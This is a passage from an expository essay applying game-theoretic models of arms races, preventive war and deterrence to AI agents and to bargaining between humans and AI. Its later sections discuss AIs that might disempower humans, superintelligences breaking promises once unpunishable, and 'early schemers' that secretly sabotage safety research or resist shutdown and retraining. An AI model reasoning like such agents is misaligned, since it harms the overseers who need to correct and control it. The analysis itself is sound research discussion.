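A simple case with three kinds of agent shows how arming can spread. Let μ be 0.05 and d be 6. Suppose 1% of agents are committed betrayers, 10% are wary agents with a cost of 0.1, and 89% are peaceable agents with a cost of 0.5. The break-even probability is about 0.8% for the wary agents and 7.6% for the peaceable ones. The 1% who are committed betrayers are enough to make the wary agents arm, which raises the share of agents arming to 11%. That is above 7.6%, so the peaceable agents arm too, although they would have stayed unarmed if they had thought only about the committed betrayers. Every agent ends up armed, even though 99% would have preferred that nobody was.

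Baliga and Sjöström let costs vary continuously, so there is always some agent only slightly more reluctant to arm than the last one that did. Whether the spread stops depends on how many agents there are at each level of cost. Let F(c) be the share of agents whose cost is c or less. If all the agents with lower costs arm, an agent with cost c that stays unarmed can expect to lose F(c)d. The *multiplier condition* is that this loss is at least as large as the cost of arming, for every possible cost:

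F(c)d ≥ c

By their Theorem 1, if the condition holds, the only equilibrium is for everyone to arm. This is true for any μ above zero, so the committed betrayers who set off the spread can be as rare as one in a billion. If the condition fails for some cost, there is also an equilibrium in which some agents stay unarmed, provided μ is small enough.

The condition always holds if costs are spread evenly between zero and some maximum below d. It can fail if few agents have low costs, because each round of fear then spreads to too few new agents to frighten the next group.

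### How a larger loss changes the outcome

Suppose costs run from 0 to 1 and the share of agents with costs below c is F(c) = c², so low costs are rare. If μ is 0.05, the committed betrayers are the agents with costs below 0.05, and they make up 0.05² = 0.25% of the population.

In an equilibrium where some agents stay unarmed, there must be a cost c\* at which an agent is indifferent. All agents with lower costs arm, and their share is c\*². So c\* has to satisfy

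c\* = 0.05 + (d − 0.05)c\*²

When d is 1.5, the smaller solution is about 0.054. Its square is about 0.3%, so hardly anyone arms except the committed betrayers. A second solution, at about 0.635, has 40% of agents arming, but it is unstable. If agents expect slightly more than 40% to arm, an even larger share will want to, and the share rises until everyone arms. The peaceful equilibrium can therefore withstand fear only up to the point where agents expect about 40% to arm.

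| Loss from being caught unarmed (d) | Share arming in the most peaceful equilibrium | Expected share arming that would tip everyone into arming |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.3% | more than 40% |
| 3 | 0.4% | more than 7.7% |
| 5 | 0.8% | more than 1.2% |
| 6 | 100% | no extra fear needed |

The two solutions meet at d = 5.05, where 1% of agents arm. When d is above 5.05, 4 × 0.05 × (d − 0.05) is greater than 1, so the equation has no solution and everyone arms.

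The change is sudden, but the reasoning behind it goes step by step. When d is 6, the 0.25% of agents who are committed betrayers give those who are slightly more reluctant a reason to arm, which raises the share who arm to 0.42%. Five rounds of this reasoning raise it to 1%, and ten raise it to about 4%. The next three rounds raise it to 9%, 35% and 100%.

The calculation of acceptable risk in the previous section would miss this if A counted only committed betrayers. In the example, the most peaceful agent has a cost of 1. When d is 6, its break-even probability is about 16%, while only 0.25% of agents are committed betrayers. If it considered only those betrayers, it would stay unarmed until d reached about 380. Once it allows for everyone else's fear, it has to arm as soon as d passes 5.05. A larger loss reduces the risk an agent can accept and increases the risk it faces, even though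 the number of committed betrayers hasn't changed.

However, this holds only if μ is not too small. The multiplier condition fails in this example for every value of d, since c²d is less than c whenever c is below 1/d. By the second part of Theorem 1, a peaceful equilibrium must therefore exist if μ is small enough. When d is 6, reducing μ from 0.05 to 0.04 is enough to restore it, and only about 0.4% of agents then arm. The peaceful equilibrium lasts until d is about 25 when μ is 0.01, and until d is about 250 when μ is 0.001. But for any fixed μ, a large enough loss makes everyone arm, and a total loss may be that large.

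### What can stop the spread

Arming can't spread from one group to the next if the gap between them is large enough. If only 0.5% of agents in the three-group case were committed betrayers, the wary agents would stay unarmed because their break-even probability is 0.8%, and the peaceable agents would then stay unarmed too. Baliga and Sjöström contrast their model with Kydd's (1997), in which states are either greedy or merely want security. If greedy states are rare enough there, the others have no reason to arm. With only a few distinct types, there is always some share of committed betrayers too small to make the others arm. Human leaders probably differ by degrees, but if most AI agents ran on a handful of models, they might fall into a few distinct groups.

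The spread also stops if one side's preferences are openly known. In the earlier case with F(c) = c² and d = 6, everyone arms. But if it becomes public knowledge that A's cost is 0.5, while B's remains secret, there is an equilibrium in which A stays unarmed and B arms only if it is a committed betrayer. B has no reason to fear A, so A has to worry only about the 0.25% chance that B wants to arm anyway. This equilibrium exists if A's known cost is above about 0.065, as it is for 99.6% of agents.

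It would work equally well if B's cost were public and A's were secret. But it isn't enough for A to discover B's cost without B knowing, because B would still be afraid of A. An agent can therefore make itself safer by proving that it is peaceful, if inspection or some other means allows it. Even this fails when d is above about 380, because the committed betrayers alone then give every agent enough reason to arm.

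Baliga and Sjöström also assume that agents are quite unsure about each other's costs. If A and B are each almost certain that the other's cost is close to 0.5, too few agents have low costs for the multiplier condition to hold. For the condition to fail in this way, A and B need a fairly good idea of each other's actual payoffs. Knowing that they are probably in a stag hunt, as they do in all of these examples, isn't enough.

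Some agents might refuse to arm even if they were sure the other side would. Baliga and Sjöström's *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict* adds these committed doves to the model. Agents almost as peaceful then choose not to arm because they might be facing a dove, which leads slightly less peaceful agents not to arm either. Restraint spreads this way among the more peaceful agents while fear spreads among the less peaceful ones, so not everyone arms.

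A committed dove in this model is an agent that would rather be caught unarmed than arm. The larger the loss from being caught unarmed, the fewer such agents there will be, and hardly any agent that weighs consequences would prefer a total loss to arming. But a developer might be able to build an AI that never arms, whatever the threat. If other agents knew that many such AIs existed, they would have less to fear.

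Fear may also make an agent back down instead of arming if resisting is as ruinous as being betrayed. In the arms race model, arming protects an agent from the loss d. *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2017) instead models two sides that can each challenge the other for territory, with a damaging conflict if neither gives way. When conflict does little damage and moving first is a large advantage, each side becomes more aggressive as it comes to expect aggression from the other. Otherwise, and especially when conflict is very damaging, a side that expects aggression is more likely to back down. The danger is then that each side will push too far because it expects the other to give way. So A needs to know whether its defences would save it. If they wouldn't, B's fear of A might make B retreat instead of arming.

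### When two agents are alike

In the arms race model, A can't infer anything about B's cost of arming from its own. Baliga and Sjöström think this is reasonable for countries, because the cost depends on things like a leader's other goals or a country's access to nuclear material. They compare their model with one by Carlsson and van Damme (1993), in which the two sides face the same payoffs and each observes them with a small error.

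A small measurement error can spread fear very widely. Suppose A and B have the same cost of arming, but each measures it slightly wrong. An agent on the edge of arming thinks the other is about equally likely to have measured a slightly lower cost or a slightly higher one, so it puts the chance that the other will arm at about 50%, however rare committed betrayers are.

With F(c) = c², μ = 0.05 and d = 1.5, only 0.3% of agents armed in the most peaceful equilibrium when their costs were unrelated. If the agents instead have the same cost and each measures it with a small error, they arm at least whenever the cost is below about 0.775, which happens in 60% of cases. When d is above 1.95, everyone arms. Players in this kind of model choose the *risk-dominant* action, the one that does better against an opponent equally likely to choose either action.

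AI systems trained in similar ways may be closer to this case than two countries are. If so, A shouldn't relax just because committed betrayers are rare. A would need to ask whether staying unarmed is still worthwhile when B is as likely to arm as not.

### Should a small chance of an aggressor matter?

Scholars of international relations have long disagreed about how states should respond to a small chance that a neighbour is an aggressor. Offensive realists argue that a state can never be sure of another's intentions, so it should gather as much power as it safely can. Defensive realists reply that most states mainly want security, and that a state that arms against every possible aggressor will frighten peaceful states and make itself less safe.

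In the arms race model, either defensive or offensive realists can be right with the same 0.25% of committed betrayers. When d is 1.5, nearly everyone can stay unarmed, as defensive realists would hope. When d is 6, every agent has to arm, including the most peaceful. But the reason they have to arm is closer to the defensive realists' account, since almost all of the danger comes from frightened agents rather than aggressors. Offensive realists could answer that an agent caught unarmed loses just as much whether the other side was afraid or aggressive.

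The model can't show how often fear is the real cause of conflict. During the Cold War, some people thought that wars came from mutual distrust and wanted the United States to reassure the Soviet Union, while others thought that wars came from undeterred aggressors and wanted a tough policy. Baliga and Sjöström say their paper can't settle this dispute because it assumes that distrust is the cause. They add that arming might prevent a war by deterring an attack, which their model leaves out because it ends when the two sides have armed.

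### What unenforced talk can do

If A and B try to calm each other by talking before they decide, their claims to be peaceful seem as uninformative as claims to be tough were in Fearon's bargaining. Even the most aggressive agent wants the other to stay unarmed, so it too would claim to be peaceful.

Baliga and Sjöström show that talk can make arming rare, even when the multiplier condition holds and everyone would arm without talk. Their Theorem 2 relies on dividing agents into three groups. If there are only two, with tough agents sending an aggressive message and the rest a conciliatory one, everyone still arms.

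| Group | Cost of arming | Message | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very tough, including all committed betrayers | Lowest | Conciliatory | Always arms |
| Fairly tough | Slightly higher | Aggressive | Arms unless the other's message is also aggressive |
| Normal | Higher still | Conciliatory | Arms only if the other's message is aggressive |

Very tough agents lie by sending a conciliatory message because they want to arm against an unarmed opponent. Normal agents send the same message honestly, since an aggressive one would draw them into more arms races. Fairly tough agents care most about not being unarmed when the other side arms, so they send an aggressive message. This ensures that both sides stay unarmed if the opponent is also fairly tough, and that both arm if it isn't.

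The fear stops spreading because the fairly tough agents, which would have passed it along, identify themselves by sending the other message instead of the conciliatory one. A normal agent that receives a conciliatory message therefore knows that the sender is either very tough or normal.

For example, suppose costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, d is 1.5 and μ is 0.0025, so 0.25% of agents are again committed betrayers. Everyone arms without talk, but talk allows an equilibrium in which about 6% of agents are very tough, 4% fairly tough and 90% normal. In that equilibrium, an agent arms only 13% of the time. If μ is 0.0001, it arms less than 3% of the time.

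But this puts honest agents at risk, since a normal agent has a 6% chance of meeting a very tough one and being caught unarmed. Baliga and Sjöström show that no exchange of messages can remove this danger completely. If talk prevents any arms races, committed betrayers must sometimes be able to arm against an opponent that trusted them.

Talk is also less useful when the possible loss is large. In the same example, with μ at 0.0025, raising d from 1.5 to 6 increases the chance that an agent arms from 13% to 23%. When d is above about 23, no equilibrium of this kind exists. Theorem 2 guarantees that arming will be rare only if μ is small enough, and the larger the loss, the smaller μ must be.

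Baliga and Sjöström give historical examples of each of these ways of talking. In 1912 Britain hoped that friendly conversation would prevent a naval race with Germany, and Churchill proposed a pause in shipbuilding for the following year. Germany responded aggressively, and the race went ahead. In 1935 Hitler agreed to limit the German fleet to 35% of the British one, but he didn't intend to keep to it. In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a successful treaty limiting nuclear tests, and both sides may have been sincere.

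Talk can't help if the two sides are known to be in a prisoner's dilemma, because each would arm whatever the other said. They may well be in one if striking first gives a large advantage. Talk also can't solve the problem of false alarms, because an agent with a faulty warning system may attack even if everything it said was honest.

### A laboratory test

Experiments on simpler stag hunts, in which both players know the payoffs, have given mixed results on whether communication helps players cooperate. Khan (2017), in *Essays in the Experimental Analysis of Conflict*, describes one by Charness in which messages helped when players sent them before choosing their own move. In another, Clark and colleagues found that agreements were fragile when each player, whatever their own plan, wanted the other to cooperate.

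Khan tested the arms race model with 160 people at the University of Birmingham. Each person played once, for money, with an anonymous partner, and chose between X, which stood for arming, and Y. The gain from being the only one to arm was 5 points, and the loss from being unarmed against an armed partner was 11. A computer gave each person a private cost of arming, which had a 10% chance of being 3, a 40% chance of being 5.1 and a 50% chance of being higher. The higher cost was 9 in half of the sessions. In the other half it was 8, which was supposed to satisfy the multiplier condition. Half of the participants could also exchange free-form messages with their partners before choosing.

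| Number who armed | Without messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|
| Higher cost of 9 | 22 of 40 | 3 of 40 |
| Higher cost of 8 | 26 of 40 | 3 of 40 |

Messages made a large difference, far too large to be due to chance. The multiplier condition made little difference, and a gap as large as the one between 22 and 26 would arise by chance more than a third of the time.

This is only a weak test of whether arming spreads. When the higher cost was 8, a person with that cost who expected everyone with a lower cost to arm faced a 50% chance that their partner would arm. Arming was then worth it up to a cost of 5 + 6 × 0.5 = 8, so the peaceful half of the group, who had the higher cost, had no payoff-based reason to prefer arming to not arming.

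The result for messages is stronger, but it doesn't show that people followed the pattern in Theorem 2. Participants could write whatever they liked, including explicit promises. On average, about four people in each group of 40 would have had a cost of 3, and would have earned more by arming whatever their partner did. Only three armed, so some people may have kept their word when they could have profited by breaking it, and we can't assume that an AI would do the same. The stakes were also small. Someone caught unarmed still earned 3 points, worth £1.50, so nobody risked losing everything by trusting a stranger.

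### When a third party does the talking

Talk can also make arming more likely if it comes from someone who wants a conflict. In *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict*, Baliga and Sjöström add a provocateur who knows how willing A is to arm, wants A to arm, and can send a public message. They mention Ariel Sharon's 2000 visit to the Temple Mount in Jerusalem, which helped set off the Second Intifada, as a possible example of such a message.

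The provocateur sends a message only when A would otherwise stay peaceful but can be frightened into arming. B hears the message and expects A to arm, so B arms, and A then arms because B has. This works even though both know exactly what the provocateur wants. If A alone ignored the message, B would still arm and A would face B unarmed.

The provocateur also does harm by staying silent. B can then infer that A isn't one of the relatively peaceful agents that a message would have frightened, which makes B more inclined to arm. Both A and B would be better off without the provocateur.

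Khan also tested this idea by having a third person recommend an action to the players. More people chose the aggressive option in some versions with a recommendation, but none of the differences were statistically significant. Some players may have ignored the recommendations. Ignoring them is also an equilibrium, and a better one for both players.

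## Judging promises when one side is growing stronger

In the arms race, A and B were afraid because neither knew enough about the other. Fearon describes a kind of war that can start even when both sides are fully informed. They understand each other's motives, they agree on who would probably win, and neither is unusually greedy. But one side will soon be much stronger and able to demand more than it promised to accept. The other side can foresee this and may launch a preventive attack.

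### A promise that fails in two periods

Suppose A and B are bargaining over a prize worth 1 in each of two periods. If they fight, the winner keeps the prize from then on, but the fighting destroys a tenth of what remains. A's probability of winning is 0.7 now, but B is about to start using a large new data centre, and in the second period A's probability would be 0.1.

Attacking now is worth 0.7 × 0.9 × 2 = 1.26 to A. To persuade A to wait, B could let A have the whole prize in the first period, which is worth 1. But in the second period B could get 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 by fighting, so B won't settle for less, and A will get at most 0.19. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1.19 to A, so A attacks.

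The attack leaves B with an expected 0.54, so the two sides get 1.8 between them instead of 2. Both would do better if A took the first prize and 0.3 of the second, which would give A 1.3 and B 0.7. B might offer this sincerely. But B needs A's consent only in the first period, while A still has a good chance of winning a war. In the second period, B could get 0.81 by fighting instead of the 0.7 it agreed to, and A could get only 0.09, so A would have no way to make B keep to the deal.

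Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) gives a general condition for this kind of war. War follows if the rising side's value of fighting grows from one period to the next by more than the *bargaining surplus*, which is what peace would leave over after each side had received as much as it could expect from fighting. In the example, B's value of fighting grows by 0.27, from 0.54 to 0.81, while the surplus is 2 − 1.26 − 0.54 = 0.2. If A's later chance of winning were 0.2 instead of 0.1, B's value of fighting would grow by only 0.18, so A could wait.

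Peace is harder to maintain when the agents have a long future at stake. Powell also considers a prize that renews forever and agents that value the future almost as much as the present. In that case, if war destroys a tenth of the prize, a sudden shift of just over 11 percentage points in the chance of winning is enough to cause war. B can still give A the whole of today's prize, but that is a tiny part of what A stands to lose.

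The speed of the shift also matters. Suppose the prize renews forever and each agent values every period 10% less than the one before. If A's chance of winning drops from 0.7 to 0.1 in a single period, attacking is worth 6.3 and waiting is worth at most 2.7, so A attacks. If the same drop is spread evenly over seven periods, waiting is worth up to 6.1 and A still attacks. If it is spread over eight, waiting is worth up to 6.4, so a peaceful bargain is possible. A slower decline gives A more time to obtain concessions while it is strong enough to insist on them.

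### Why the declining side attacks

In this example, A attacks because waiting would leave it with a bad bargain in the second period, even though there would be no war then. Fearon says a declining state in this position fears the peace it will have to accept. Before the First World War, Germany's leaders worried about Russia's growing military power. Even if Russia never attacked, it would have been able to push harder in the Balkans, which Austrian and German leaders thought would endanger Austria-Hungary. Russia might have wished to promise restraint, but Fearon thinks such a promise would have been so obviously unenforceable that it wasn't worth proposing.

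Fearon doesn't claim that this fear alone caused the war. German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would accept Austria's demands on Serbia, but the prospect of decline made them more willing to risk a Russian refusal.

Better information doesn't solve the problem and can even bring war closer. Powell's example is Britain in the 1930s, which made larger and larger concessions while it was unsure what would satisfy Hitler. After Germany occupied what was left of Czechoslovakia, British leaders grew more confident that satisfying him would take more than they were willing to give.

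The model also implies that the rising side should keep the peace, since it only has to wait. Monteiro and Debs (2018) object in *An Economic Theory of War* that Germany and Japan were weak and rising when they entered the Second World War. One possible reason is that a rising agent may expect a preventive attack and try to strike first. So A can't assume that B will be patient just because B is growing stronger.

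### Concessions that change the balance

The bargain itself can also shift power. In 1939 the Soviet Union demanded some tiny Finnish islands that Stalin apparently thought he needed to defend Leningrad. The Finns refused, partly because they didn't trust him not to use the islands to demand more, and the two countries fought a war that Fearon says both clearly wished to avoid.

Small concessions needn't lead to war, though. Powell describes a later model of Fearon's in which two states bargain over territory that helps its holder win a war. If each small piece of land changes the odds of winning only slightly, the states never fight. The stronger one makes a series of demands, each just small enough for the other to accept. War becomes possible when one piece, such as a mountain pass, changes the odds abruptly. Even if A avoids war, it might still lose most of what it has through gradual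 concessions.

A large advantage from striking first has a similar effect, even if neither side is growing stronger. If A chooses to talk, B gets the chance to attack first, which shifts power towards B. In Powell's model with patient agents and a war that destroys a tenth of the prize, peace fails if striking first instead of second raises the chance of winning by more than about 11 percentage points. Fearon doubts that this alone explains many wars. European leaders in 1914 believed strongly in the advantage of striking first, but they had lived at peace for years with the same weapons.

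### What fast-growing AI changes

B's strength might change much faster than a state's. A state needs years to build an army, but a software update could reach every copy of an AI system in a day. If A knows the update is coming, it may have only days in which to collect payment or attack. States that compete to build AI could face the same problem. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues that the inability to commit adds to a significant risk of war before any state develops superintelligence (AI far more capable than people).

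In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Goldstein applies bargaining models of war to humans and AGIs whose goals conflict. He considers AIs that are roughly as powerful as humanity, because the models don't apply once one side can easily destroy the other. He expects power to shift towards AIs because more data and computing power make models more capable, some abilities appear suddenly as models grow, and AIs may help design better AIs. Humans would then be the declining side and might attack while they still could.

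Goldstein thinks AIs and humans would also be unusually likely to disagree about who would win a war. Scores on multiple-choice tests are weak evidence of how an AI would perform in a war, and there would be no earlier wars between the two sides to learn from. Some people may refuse to believe that AIs can be independent agents, and so put humanity's chance of victory at 100%.

He also expects such a war to be hard to limit. Human enemies sometimes spare each other's cities because each has cities to lose. AIs may have no civilians or territory that humans could agree to spare in return, and their data centres may stand inside human cities.

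Two of the most important bargains would themselves shift power. AIs might want the right to improve themselves, and humans might want a switch that turns AIs off. Goldstein sees no obvious compromise on self-improvement, since even a limited right would give AIs some additional power. But in Fearon's territorial model, a limited shift is much less dangerous than an abrupt one, so the two sides might agree on many small improvements, with a payment or an inspection after each. An off-switch looks harder to divide, but it could cover only some data centres or require the consent of several parties.

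The argument from sudden abilities also has to show that when a model suddenly starts passing a test it used to fail, its chance of winning a war jumps too. That may not happen, because the chance of winning also depends on factories, power supplies and access to weapons. Goldstein's case is strongest if AIs already control many of these things when their abilities improve.

### Whether legal rights would help

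In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib propose giving AIs the right to own property and make contracts. They start from a prisoner's dilemma in which humans can try to shut down or retrain an AI, and the AI can try to disempower humans. Each side gets 3,000 if both stay peaceful and 1,000 if both attack. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack.

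Trade could change the game by making peace more valuable. If it raised the value of peace to 5,500 for each side and left the other payoffs unchanged, neither side would gain by attacking a peaceful partner. The game would then be a stag hunt, and each side should keep the peace if it thinks the chance of the other attacking is below one-third. A smaller increase, to 4,500 for example, would leave both sides in a prisoner's dilemma.

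Rights seem to help only while the AI needs its human partners. If the AI becomes able to do everything humans do for it, and the value of attacking rises from 5,000 to 10,000, trade worth 5,500 no longer gives it a reason to stay peaceful. Supporters of rights can answer that a stronger agent still gains from trade if humans have a comparative advantage in some work, because the agent is then free to do what it does best. But those gains are not enough if the land and energy humans use would be worth more to the AI than anything humans could sell it.

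Supporters have a better answer if there are many AIs. An AI that relies on courts to protect its property from other AIs may not want to show that the courts can't protect humans. This works as long as no AI, or group of AIs, is strong enough to do without the courts.

### Whether a superintelligence would keep its word

*AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), describes a young AI that humans could still shut down. The humans let it become superintelligent in return for its promise to give them a large share of the universe's resources. Yudkowsky and Soares reject such bargains. They expect the AI to break its promise because humans will no longer be able to punish it.

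Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect honour to help either. In their view, people often keep promises they would gain by breaking because our ancestors dealt with the same people again and again, and a general dislike of cheating was easier to evolve than an ability to cheat only when it was safe. Training an AI is a different process and probably wouldn't produce the same instinct. Even people often break their promises when power is very unequal, as European colonists did when they broke treaties with Native American tribes that could no longer resist.

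The young AI might be sincere, but Yudkowsky and Soares think of it and the later superintelligence as different people. Most adults don't feel bound by promises they made at age four. Even if the young AI found a way to bind its later self, humans couldn't tell, because they can't read its mind well enough to predict what it will become. Two superintelligences might read each other's minds this well, so Yudkowsky and Soares are more hopeful about agreements between AIs.

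One objection is that humans might have no better option. In an example from the supplement, a reckless rival is two months from building an AI that would kill everyone and destroy the AI offering the deal. Suppose humans would get 50 from a kept promise, nothing from a broken one and 5 on average from refusing. The break-even probability of betrayal is then (50 − 5)/50, or 90%, so humans should accept even if the AI is only 15% likely to keep its word.

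Yudkowsky and Soares make a good case that if humans are desperate enough to release any AI that makes a promise, a superintelligence can look back and see that its release didn't depend on whether it would keep that promise. It then has no practical reason to keep its promise. The probability of betrayal may therefore be above 90% because humans would accept a risk that high.

But their argument doesn't show that every deal with an AI must fail. They accept that weaker AIs may keep promises, and they note that some rulers have generously rewarded foreign supporters without having to. Their case is strongest against deals in which humans give up control before the AI does its part, and much weaker against deals in which the AI has to do its part while humans can still shut it down.

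### Deals with AIs that are still weak

Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* (2025), by Stastny, Järviniemi and Shlegeris, proposes deals of this kind. An *early schemer* is an AI that secretly works against its developers but has no more than about a 1% chance of gaining significant control over the future. It can expect more capable models to replace it, so here the AI is the side in decline. It could sabotage safety research to help a later AI take over, but that AI may have different goals and no reason to reward it. Humans have an advantage over the later AI because they can already negotiate with the early schemer, while the later AI doesn't exist yet.

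Under the proposal, a developer donates money to a foundation whose trustees represent the AI's interests. In return, the AI stops its sabotage, reveals how it is dangerous and reports any security weaknesses it knows about. The foundation invests most of the money until people have better tools to check whether the AI kept the deal. It then spends the money as the AI wished, provided this does no harm. The AI also gains a reason to keep humans in control, since it gets paid only if they remain in control.

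Suppose full control of the future is worth 100 to the AI and it has a 1% chance of getting it. If its values are linear, scheming is worth 1. An offer of 2 is worth 1.2 if the AI thinks humans are 60% likely to keep the promise, but only 0.8 if it thinks they are 40% likely to. If the AI had a 30% chance of gaining control, it would want an offer of more than 50, even at 60% confidence. Humans can therefore offer much less if they make a deal early. A comment on *Making deals with early schemers* adds that AIs with bounded values could be satisfied with very little, like the AI described earlier that preferred $394 to trying to take over the universe.

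The main difficulty is that humans must now make a believable promise. The AI can't sue, because it isn't a legal person. It may reveal its secrets, receive nothing and have no memory of the conversation afterwards. A larger offer can make up for some of its doubt, but Redwood Research warns that an implausibly large one may be less believable. The foundation helps because the AI has to trust the foundation's trustees more than the company that built it. But a future government could still change the law or seize the money, and the AI would be unable to object.

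*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* therefore suggests prioritizing deals that both sides can complete and check soon, without any long-term promise by humans. For example, an AI might report a security weakness and be paid as soon as engineers confirm it. Short deals can't cover everything, since it may be years before anyone can tell whether an AI held back its best research ideas.

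It is also unclear whether an AI can make a deal at all. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* points out that a deal needs someone who wants something and someone else who knows what they want. A model might accept an offer in one conversation and act on different goals in another, or accept even though it had never been scheming. Redwood Research suggests paying only if the AI was scheming and could help, but establishing that may again take years.

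### Promises made before anyone knows who will win

Some bargains are possible only while neither side knows which will be stronger. Suppose A and B each have a 50% chance of ending up with all 100 units of a resource, and each values any amount at its square root. An even split is worth √50, or about 7.1, to each, while the gamble is worth only 5, so both would sign an agreement to share. But once B learns that it has won, keeping everything is worth 10, and B would no longer sign. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) argues that people may lose a great deal of value if they put off all such agreements until after AGI. The usual case for delay is that people will understand the world and their own values better by then, and a binding early agreement could lock in their mistakes.

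Early agreements also have to hold once the AIs that will carry them out exist. Two companies might agree to take fewer risks and share the profits from AGI. The winner's AI could then hide the profits where the loser would never find them, or overwhelm the courts with legal arguments. One proposed solution is to build AIs that obey the law even when their owners would profit from breaking it, and to let each company inspect the other's AIs to check that they do. The agreement would then depend on the law instead of the winner's goodwill, but a sufficiently powerful company or government might rewrite the law.

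### How the stronger side can make waiting worthwhile

In the two-period example, A attacked because waiting was worth 0.07 less to it than fighting. War would leave B worse off, so B has a strong incentive to close that gap before A decides.

| Change to the example | Attacking now | Most A can get by waiting |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.26 | 1.19 |
| B grows less, so A's later chance of winning is 0.2 | 1.26 | 1.28 |
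| A trustee holds a tenth of the second prize for A, where B can't take it | 1.26 | 1.27 |
| A keeps control of something that makes a later war destroy 20% | 1.26 | 1.28 |

Slower growth helps only if A can be sure that B will keep to it. A promise by B to leave half its new data centre switched off is as weak as a promise to share the prize, because B could turn the rest on later. B would do better not to install the chips. Goldstein recommends limits on the growth of AI capabilities and on AIs' ability to improve other AIs. A side may find such limits hard to accept if it has another rival that keeps growing.

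Fearon explains the old European custom of "compensation" as a transfer in advance. States that gained territory were expected to let their rivals gain some too, which reduced the rivals' reasons to attack. A could take a transfer and then attack while it is still the stronger side, so in the table the trustee releases A's share only when the second period begins, and only if A has kept the peace.

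Lasting control means that A keeps something B will still need, or can't safely seize, after B becomes stronger. For example, A might run the only factory that can repair B's chips. Goldstein suggests giving AIs their own territory, perhaps in Antarctica, so that each side would hold something definite and have a clear border to respect. But control lasts only until B can replace what A has, which would be two years if B could build its own factory in that time.

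A can look for several signs that a promise depends on the current balance of power. B may be sincere even when these signs are present, as it was in the two-period example.

- A has to do its part now, and B's part falls due after B has become stronger.
- The only penalty for breaking the promise is something A can do today but won't be able to do by then, such as switching B off.
- B would refuse the same terms if the two sides negotiated again on the day its payment falls due.
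- Retraining, an upgrade or a change of leadership will come between the agent that makes the promise and the one that has to keep it.
- The court or trustee that is supposed to enforce the promise has no power over B except what A can lend it.
- B offers A a large share later but won't hand over even a small one now.

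## Limiting the damage so that betrayal can be deterred

Many agreements hold without a court to enforce them because the parties expect to deal with each other again. If B cheats A, A can refuse to cooperate later, and B may lose more than it gained. But A can do this only if it survives the betrayal.

### When retaliation is enough

Suppose A and B play a prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, with T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1. Each values a payoff in the next round at δ (delta) times the same payoff now. If δ is 0.9, a unit in the next round is worth 0.9 now, and a unit in the round after that is worth 0.81. δ is lower for an agent that is impatient or expects the dealings to end soon. *On the suitability of the 2 x 2 games* follows the political scientist Axelrod in calling the chance that the dealings continue the "shadow of the future".

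A now threatens permanent retaliation. It will cooperate until B betrays it, and never again after that. If B keeps the agreement forever, it gets R in every round, which adds up to R/(1 − δ). If B betrays A, it gets T once and P in every later round. B does at least as well by keeping the agreement when

R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

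With these payoffs, δ must be at least 0.5. At δ = 0.9, keeping the agreement is worth 30 to B and betraying A is worth 14. Permanent retaliation is a harsh rule but a useful test. *Kinship can hinder cooperation in heterogeneous populations* (2023) finds that two unequal players can sustain cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma if they can do so with only three strategies: always cooperating, always betraying, and retaliating forever.

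### When the victim doesn't survive

Now suppose a betrayal eliminates A. B gets T once, as before, but in every later round it gets E, the value of having everything to itself. P no longer matters, because nobody is left to retaliate. B keeps the agreement only if R is at least (1 − δ)T + δE.

| B's payoff in each round after the betrayal | Weight on the next round needed for cooperation |
|---|---|
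| 1 (A survives and retaliates) | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.67 |
| 2.5 | 0.8 |
| 2.9 | 0.95 |
| 3 or more | No weight below 1 is enough |

If E is at least R, B gains in the first round and loses nothing afterwards, so it won't cooperate however patient it is. E could be below R if B needs A for something, such as repairs that only A can do. But if the two are only sharing power plants, B will probably be better off with all of them.

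Patience can even make B more dangerous. Suppose attacking gives B −10 in the first round and 5 in every round after that. With a δ of 0.8, keeping the agreement is worth 15 and attacking is worth 10. With a δ of 0.9, keeping it is worth 30 and attacking is worth 35. The more patient agent attacks because it gives more weight to the gains that follow the first-round loss.

So far the attack always succeeds. Let s be its chance of success, and suppose A survives a failed attack and retaliates, which leaves B with P. A very patient B then attacks only if sE + (1 − s)P is more than R, or

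s > (R − P)/(E − P)

If E is 5 and P is 1, B needs a more than 50% chance of success for an attack to be worthwhile. If A can retaliate so severely that P is −10, B needs about 87%. A can therefore deter B by making success less likely or failure worse for B, even if an attack remains possible.

### Reserves that survive a first strike

Schelling applied this reasoning to nuclear weapons. When two sides can each destroy the other, the balance between them is stable only if each could still strike back after being attacked first. Deterrence therefore depends on the force that would survive an attack. Schelling valued 200 bombers that are safe from attack as highly as 2,000 that each have a 10% chance of surviving.

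This led him to doubt that fewer weapons always make war less likely. Suppose a country needs 100 surviving missiles to deter an attack, and each missile fired at it has an even chance of destroying one of the country's missiles.

| Missiles the defender has | Missiles an attacker needs to leave fewer than 100 |
|---|---|
| 200 | Just over 200 |
| 400 | More than 800 |
| 800 | More than 2,400 |

If a treaty allowed each side 200 missiles, a side could disarm the other by hiding a few extra, but if it allowed 800, a cheat would have to hide 1,600 to do the same. Schelling considered the example too simplified to be a strong argument for arms races. It assumes, for instance, that the attacker can't see which missiles it has already destroyed and aim the next salvo at the rest.

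Each side also has a reason to want the other's reserve to be safe. If B fears that A could disarm it, B may strike first, so A gains when B's missiles are on submarines that A can't find. Schelling thought the United States had to search for ways to detect submarines, in case the Soviet Union found a way first, while hoping that none existed. He also preferred weapons that could hurt a population but couldn't hit missiles, because they could punish an attack but were no use in a first strike. He compared this arrangement to the old custom of exchanging hostages.

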